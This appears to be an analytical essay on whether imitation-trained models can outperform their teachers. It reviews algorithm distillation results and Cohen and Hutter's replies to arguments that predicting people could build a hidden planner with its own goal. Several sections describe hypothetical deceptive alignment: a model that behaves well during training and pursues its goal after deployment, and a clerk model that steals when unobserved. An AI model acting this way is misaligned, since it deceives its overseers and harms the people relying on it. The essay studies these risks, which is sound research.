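Large groups of people seldom all make the same mistake, because they differ in training, habits and alertness, and someone usually notices what the others missed. Copies of one model share all their parameters, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the rest, and an attacker who finds such an input can use it against every copy.

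This uniformity comes from imitation errors, which every copy of the model shares, and from low sampling temperatures, which make every copy follow the majority's habit. Exact imitation alone wouldn't produce it. If one person in 1,000 would fall for a certain fraudulent email, a model that exactly imitated the pooled policy would fall for it once in 1,000 times, and separate copies of the model would choose independently. Training several models on different data could reduce the risk, but mistakes common to all the teachers would remain.

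### Learning past the end of the record

A learner can also continue for longer than its teachers did, which matters most when it copies the way they improve. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022) ran RL programs on many separate tasks and saved everything the programs did, from their first random moves to their final skill. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a history of several attempts. Because the programs improved over time, the transformer has to predict slightly better actions than those in the earlier attempts to be accurate.

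In one task, a player has 20 steps to find a hidden goal on a dark 9-by-9 grid and can see only its own coordinates. Given a new goal, the transformer explored, found it and did better on later attempts. Its parameters never changed, so everything it learned came from the record of its own attempts. A model trained only on expert play generally failed, because experts already know where the goal is and never have to search.

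The transformer needed less experience than its teacher, partly because the teacher pooled the experience of 100 players running in parallel, while each record showed only one of them improving. In another test, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth attempt by a teacher with a single player, and the transformer again learned faster than the teacher. But the teacher's final performance was slightly higher than the transformer's.

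Theory suggests that an exact copy of a learning algorithm shouldn't outperform the original. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) shows that the ideal learner acts just as the original algorithm would after any history that algorithm could produce. The learner therefore improves no further than the original. In the paper's experiments, a poor original limited results on a harder task, in which the player must find a key and then a door. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by giving more weight to training histories that show steady improvement. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) likewise treats the mix of histories as the critical design choice.

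In one later experiment, a transformer did pass the end point. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, made artificial learning histories by adding random moves to a competent policy and gradually reducing them, but never to zero. On three tasks, the transformer scored 120%, 74% and 76% more than the best policy in its data. The experiment doesn't show whether the transformer continued the trend towards fewer random moves or averaged out the remaining noise, as the chess model did. When the data rarely showed a player reaching the door, the transformer didn't learn to reach it.

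Running a model for longer than its training histories can also make it worse. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (2026), Wu, Wang and Yao trained transformers to copy three learning algorithms closely, but the copies became less accurate over longer runs. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured harm (safety cost) as well as reward (return). A model trained on histories of about 10 attempts had a return of 0.834 and a safety cost of 1.148 on its tenth attempt. By its fiftieth, its return had fallen to 0.532 and its safety cost had risen to 4.664. A model trained on histories of about 50 attempts had a return of 0.980 and a safety cost of 0.617.

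The decline can be avoided. Ma and colleagues trained a model with a compressed memory on histories interrupted by 50 irrelevant steps, and it still matched its teacher when the interruption lasted 200 steps. But only testing can show this, because the teacher's record doesn't limit what the imitator does after the record ends. If an imitator of people with forty-year careers ran for four hundred years, it would have no teacher for the last 360.

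The limit per run still holds for an exact copy that runs no longer than the recording, but $k$ has to cover the teacher's whole learning period. If a program learned to drive by crashing, its copy would also crash whenever it started to learn a new car.

| Learner | Largest ratio for one action | Largest ratio for a run | Can it do what no teacher did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on a faster computer, world waits | 1 | 1 | No |
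| Robot that moves faster than its teachers | No limit | No limit | Yes |
| Exact copies on separate, unrelated tasks | 1 | 1 | No |
| Exact copies that combine their work | 1 for familiar questions | No limit for the joint result | Yes |
| Exact copy of a learning process, within its recorded length | 1 | 1 | No |
| Copy of a learning process, past its recorded length | No limit | No limit | Yes |

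Where both ratios are 1, the limit per run holds even if hidden effects can also be beneficial.

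## Whether predicting people builds a planner inside the learner

A trained model matches its teachers only in situations like those in its training data. Its behavior elsewhere depends on the internal process it learned to match them. Some AI researchers worry that this process could be a planner, a part of the network that chooses outputs by working out their consequences, and that the planner's goals could differ from those of the people the model predicts. Their argument starts from the observation that predicting people can take more skill than those people have.

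### Writing a text and predicting it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text may require abilities its author never used. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. To write the entry "8051, 83, 97", the author only had to choose 83 and 97 and multiply them. A model that predicts the entry sees 8051 first and has to find the factors. If the primes are a thousand digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no known method makes it feasible for an ordinary computer to factor the product. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage it either.

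Scientific papers give a more realistic example. Researchers run a drug trial and then write down what happened, while a model that has read only their methods has to predict the result. This is harder than writing a realistic results section, which could report either outcome. If the model can't tell whether the drug worked, it gives each outcome a probability of 50% and has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If it knows enough biology to give the true outcome 90%, its loss falls to 0.11. Training therefore continues to favour a better understanding of biology even after the model can forecast trials better than the researchers could have before running them.

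*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example much like Cunningham's old astronomical records. A model trained to predict each position of Mars in the journal of the 16th-century astronomer Tycho Brahe would do better if it learned the laws of planetary motion, which Brahe never discovered.

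This is consistent with the proof that an exact copy only matches its teachers' average score. The proof assumes that teacher and learner act on the same information, but the researchers who ran the drug trial had seen the result when they wrote it down, while the copy has to predict it. The copy can't report results more accurately than they did, but it may beat them if they also have to forecast the result before the trial.

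Yudkowsky adds that a model has to predict people's mistakes. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can make that person's errors at the right moments without being prone to them herself.

Yudkowsky also writes in *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* that the models' training task is harder than being a human. A commenter called this comparison a type error, arguing that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that doing so perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, so the two tasks can be compared only at a stated level of performance. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to answer people who think that a model trained on human text has no reason to acquire abilities people lack.

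The narrower claim seems right, but it is about what would lower the loss, which a network with limited size and data may never learn. The book's own supplement describes language models that were trained on orbits but failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

### Why a hidden planner would matter

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes the task a system is trained on from the process it learns for doing it. Training evaluates only the outputs, so two very different processes can score equally well.

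Suppose a company trains a model on the decisions of honest purchasing clerks. The model might learn a process that works out what a clerk would do and does it. It might instead learn a process that has the goal of moving money to a certain account, and behaves like a clerk until a transfer would go unnoticed. If the records contain no such opportunity, both processes assign the same probability to every recorded decision.

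If the situation arises once in a billion decisions, there is a 37% chance that a billion training decisions include no example of it. The company might then use the model in a new office where the situation arises once in a thousand decisions. The model's expected hidden loss from theft has no limit, even though the clerks' is zero.

The danger comes from a planner whose own goal determines the output. Planning alone doesn't cause this problem. People plan, so a good imitation of them has to reproduce the results of their planning. Most of the arguments that Cohen and Hutter contest are about how an imitation learner might acquire a planner with its own goal. Cohen and Hutter restate each argument in their own words, sometimes filling gaps in the original.

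### Deciding what to think about

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky responded to proposals for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. He argued that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what information to acquire and how to search for an answer.

In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, an imitation learner contains a subroutine that directs the learner's attention, with the goal of predicting accurately. Complete control over humanity would make most goals easier to achieve, so the subroutine would try to gain that control.

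Cohen and Hutter reply by comparing two models the subroutine might have of its own effects. In the narrow model, its choices affect only the calculation of the current prediction. In the wide model, they also affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no noticeable effect outside the machine before it finishes. But the narrow model is simpler. If the wide model takes 20 more bits to describe, a learner that favours simple explanations gives it about a millionth of the narrow model's weight.

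Cohen and Hutter argue that even if the subroutine already needs a detailed picture of Earth, including its computers, to predict people, that picture isn't enough for it to compare its own options. The subroutine must also calculate what would happen if it made choices that it won't make, so the wide model needs an extra rule for inserting those choices into the picture. They add that predicting the next action is a short-term goal, which gives the subroutine less reason to seek power.

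The reply holds only if the subroutine's choices have never had a visible effect outside the calculation. This is plausible for a model trained once on a fixed collection of human text. It is less plausible if developers train the model on text that its earlier versions wrote, or if it uses tools and then receives the results. Such observations might be more likely under the wide model. If each one is twice as likely, 20 of them cancel a disadvantage of 20 bits.

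The reply concerns what the subroutine has observed, so it applies equally to a learner that predicts better than any person. The original argument also has a gap, since a system can direct its effort without any wider goal, as when a chess program divides its time between moves by a fixed formula.

### Is perfect planning simpler than human planning?

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 post by the AI researcher David Krueger, argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn something like the planning process behind them. Krueger worries that superhuman planning is probably simpler to describe than human planning, which includes shortcuts and lapses. A model biased toward simple explanations might therefore learn to pursue people's goals through superhuman planning.

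Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to explain all its data, and those data show people planning in human ways, not optimally. For example, nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a project. A learner capable of taking over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones.

Suppose a description of human planning is 500 bits longer than a description of optimal planning. Each time a person does something that the human description gives a 50% probability and the optimal one gives 10%, the human description makes up $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, of that difference. It overtakes the optimal description after about 215 such decisions, and people's writing records vastly more than that.

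Krueger called a similar objection very good but had not decided whether it settled the matter. He pictured a neural network learning partly through sudden insights. It might discover planning first and only later learn how limited human planning is, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter's reply applies better to the end of training than to the middle. The danger in the middle depends on what the model can do at that stage, and a model that only predicts fixed records has little opportunity to act.

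The reply also assumes that the data contain plenty of human lapses. Some methods for outperforming the teachers, such as training only on the top 1% of runs or repeatedly retraining a model on its best outputs, remove those lapses. If only one decision in 1,000 still shows a human limit, the learner in the example needs about 215,000 decisions to rule out optimal planning.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could assemble a dataset of purely optimal actions, because people generally can't recognise them. Computers have already assembled such datasets for chess endgames with few pieces. But optimal play in those endgames involves nothing outside the board, so a model that learned it would have no evidence that the players wanted anything beyond the game.

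### Having the ability to plan and using it

In 2023, Yudkowsky argued on Twitter that if a system can simulate a person doing means-end reasoning, it must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter's version adds that the subroutine with this ability would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends.

Cohen and Hutter accept that the ability would exist but reply that it need not control anything. A means-end subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. To predict a manager who wants to have computers manufactured, a learner might work out which emails the manager would send, but working this out doesn't send them. The subroutine could act on the world directly only if its possible actions were changes to the memory of the computer it runs on. Nothing about predicting a manager would lead the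 learner to pose the problem that way. They also argue that the prediction requires only ordinary human planning, which is good but a little lazy.

Developers can connect a model that imitates a manager to a real email account. The model's emails are then actually sent, but they still follow only the plan the manager would have made. As long as the planning is of human quality, imitation is working as intended.

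The part of the reply about human-quality planning doesn't hold for a learner that outperforms its teachers. Forecasting drug trials better than any scientist takes reasoning that no scientist has done. But predicting what will happen doesn't by itself select what to do. An engineer can add that selection by asking the model to predict the results of 1,000 proposed plans and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. If a copy proposed the plans, this is best-of-$n$ sampling, which makes any plan at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the copy.

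### Behaving well only during training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the possibility of deceptive alignment in 2019. In Cohen and Hutter's version, a network trained to imitate people contains an agent with its own goal. The agent works out that training will change its parameters if it imitates badly. To keep its goal, it imitates well until training ends, then pursues the goal after the model is deployed.

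Cohen and Hutter first point out that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, and that the paper claims only that deception could happen. They say Hubinger thinks the argument applies to every kind of machine learning.

They then dispute that the agent would acquire the necessary beliefs. It would need to believe that the world continues after the next parameter update and that some later version of the network is itself. Neither belief helps with the current prediction, they argue, so training does not favor either one. This reply has a similar weakness to the one about attention. Text on the internet describes how developers train language models, and a good predictor will learn this. It would still have to apply that knowledge to its own situation, but this may be a small step for a very capable model.

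Cohen and Hutter also reply that training would gradually destroy the agent. During training, the agent only gives another part of the network permission to imitate people, so training should replace the agent with a constant "yes" or put its parameters to better use.

A simple model shows how strong this pressure is. Let $h$ be the probability that the imitating part gives to the recorded action, $m$ the probability under the agent's own plan, and $g$ the extent to which the agent lets the imitation through. The network's probability for the action is then

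$$p = g\,h + (1-g)\,m, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ is the agent's internal signal. The training loss $-\ln p$ changes with $z$ at the rate

$$-\frac{g(1-g)(h-m)}{p}.$$

If $g = 0.9999$, $h = 0.5$ and $m = 0$, the rate is about −0.0001. Training pushes the agent towards always saying yes, but the push almost disappears once the agent nearly always says yes. The same weak push applies to every parameter that affects the output only through $z$. There is no push in situations that training doesn't include.

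Other pressures could still remove the agent. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If it shrinks them by 0.003% per step, parameters that nothing else sustains lose about 63% of their size in 33,000 steps.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this reply is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. For example, the agent and the imitating part might share parameters. They think the agent would still degrade, just as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would slowly lose its ability to recognise music if engineers stopped training it on audio.

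The reply assumes that the agent adds nothing to the accuracy of the predictions, which is harder to defend when the model predicts better than people can. If the model forecast drug trials so well because of the agent's planning, removing the agent would raise the loss, so training would preserve the agent. The reply is therefore least convincing for a learner that outperforms its teachers by using an internal agent, though Cohen and Hutter's doubts about the agent's beliefs would still apply.

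### Demons and fictional characters

In 2016, Paul Christiano described a predictor that considers many complex explanations of its data. Some of these involve intelligent beings in another world who broadcast data that happen to match human behaviour. Once the predictor relied on their data, the beings could insert well-timed errors that serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to draw our data from some range of worlds worth influencing, and that it is simpler to explain the data as drawn from that range without any beings. This assumes that the range is easy to describe without them. Christiano thinks his argument may be correct for real systems but doesn't claim that it probably is. Whether the learner outperforms its teachers makes little difference, because the dispute is over which explanation is simpler.

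In a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, a model comes to treat its own output as the story of an AI taking over the world, and continues that story. Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model has better evidence that people wrote its data, unless someone deliberately prompts it with such a story. Even then, they argue, it would write what a human author would, and no human author knows a plan that would work.

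The last step fails for a learner with abilities that no author has. Such a learner might fill in the character's plan with knowledge from many people, just as a model prompted to write as an expert may combine what several experts know. The experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that a model can take on a harmful character without anyone asking it to.

### Planning in purely predictive models

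Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have begun to test whether language models plan. Most of them look for a plan to produce a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to prepare the text in between. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" is planning if a representation of "accountant" causes it to choose "an" over "a" and then to write "accountant".

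The best evidence about models trained only to predict comes from Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model trained to predict text, with a version trained further to follow instructions. Starting with 60 simple programming tasks that the tuned model could solve, they looked for internal features that pointed to a later token. They then suppressed these features early to see whether the later token disappeared and the text leading up to it changed.

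Of the 24 tasks the team classified, the tuned model planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often did plan, but badly. In one task, which required the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, it planned for both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign from a wrong one. When the team suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula.

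This suggests that prediction alone can produce some planning, which further training improves. The difference in success rates is weaker evidence, because the team chose only tasks that the tuned model had solved.

Hanna and Ameisen also compared base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the tuned models were better at choosing between "is" and "are" before a number they had to work out. The comparison covered only the models' output, so it doesn't show how the base models made these choices.

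Prediction can also fail to teach planning. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes models that reached 100% accuracy when trained on path-finding but failed completely when they had to find paths themselves. In training, a model always sees the correct earlier steps. Suppose five corridors leave a room and only one leads to the exit. Once the model has seen the correct first step, it can predict the rest by following the corridor, so it may never learn to choose the right one. If it doesn't, then on its own it can only guess, and it reaches the exit one time in five.

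*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that training on suitably chosen reasoning traces, which record the search itself, can teach a transformer a search procedure that looks $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, where $k$ is the number of layers. That is 9 steps for 6 layers and 129 for 10. This supports Krueger's premise that a model can learn to plan by imitating planners, at least when the training data include the planning steps.

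### Planning after further training

The best-known example of planning involves Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chat model with training beyond prediction. Nainani and colleagues recount that the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, which it normally ended with "rabbit". When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Gemma-2-2B also rhymed with "habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had planned the rhyme.

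Hanna and Ameisen found that planning in the tuned Qwen-3 models grew with size. Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently chose "an" when it was correct. Amplifying the features for the planned word made smaller models choose "an" more often. In couplets, the larger models could be steered to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but they did little to adapt the preceding words to it. In ordinary stories, steering a model towards a word such as "dream" sometimes produced a fitting phrase such as "had a recurring dream". Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs included the word, made sense and adapted the preceding text to suit it.

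Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested rhyming in three model families but do not specify whether they used base or tuned models. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the end of the first line. They then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models relied on the first line's last word throughout. A model can therefore contain information about a future word without using it to guide what it writes.

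Chess networks trained by self-play look further ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network of the chess program Leela contains information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found evidence that it considers several lines of play. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that such a network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so finding a planner inside a model doesn't show that the planner determines what the model does.

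All the planning in the language models concerns the text they are currently writing. People who write couplets plan their rhymes, so a model that does the same imitates them more closely, and this doesn't make it more dangerous. None of these experiments looked for a goal that lasts from one text to the next, which is the kind deceptive alignment requires. Most of the models are also far smaller than the strongest ones now in use.

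Hanna and Ameisen suggest that predictive training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training data supply the correct next word even when the model has failed to prepare for it. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from what it wrote, even when it prepared poorly. If they are right, a strong planner is more likely to come from reinforcement learning than from imitation, and finding one in a model trained by reinforcement learning would be weak evidence that imitation produces them.

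### How far a planner could depart from its teachers

The limits depend on what the planner is for, and measuring how well the model predicts its training data can't reveal this.

| Learner | Largest ratio for one action | Largest ratio for a run | Can it do what no teacher did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy whose planner only reproduces its teachers' plans | 1 | 1 | No |
| Model that predicts results better than its teachers, used to choose among $n$ plans from an exact copy | No fixed limit | $n$ | No |
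| Model whose planner has its own goal, in situations where it imitates exactly | 1 | 1 | No |
| The same model in other situations | No limit | No limit | Yes |
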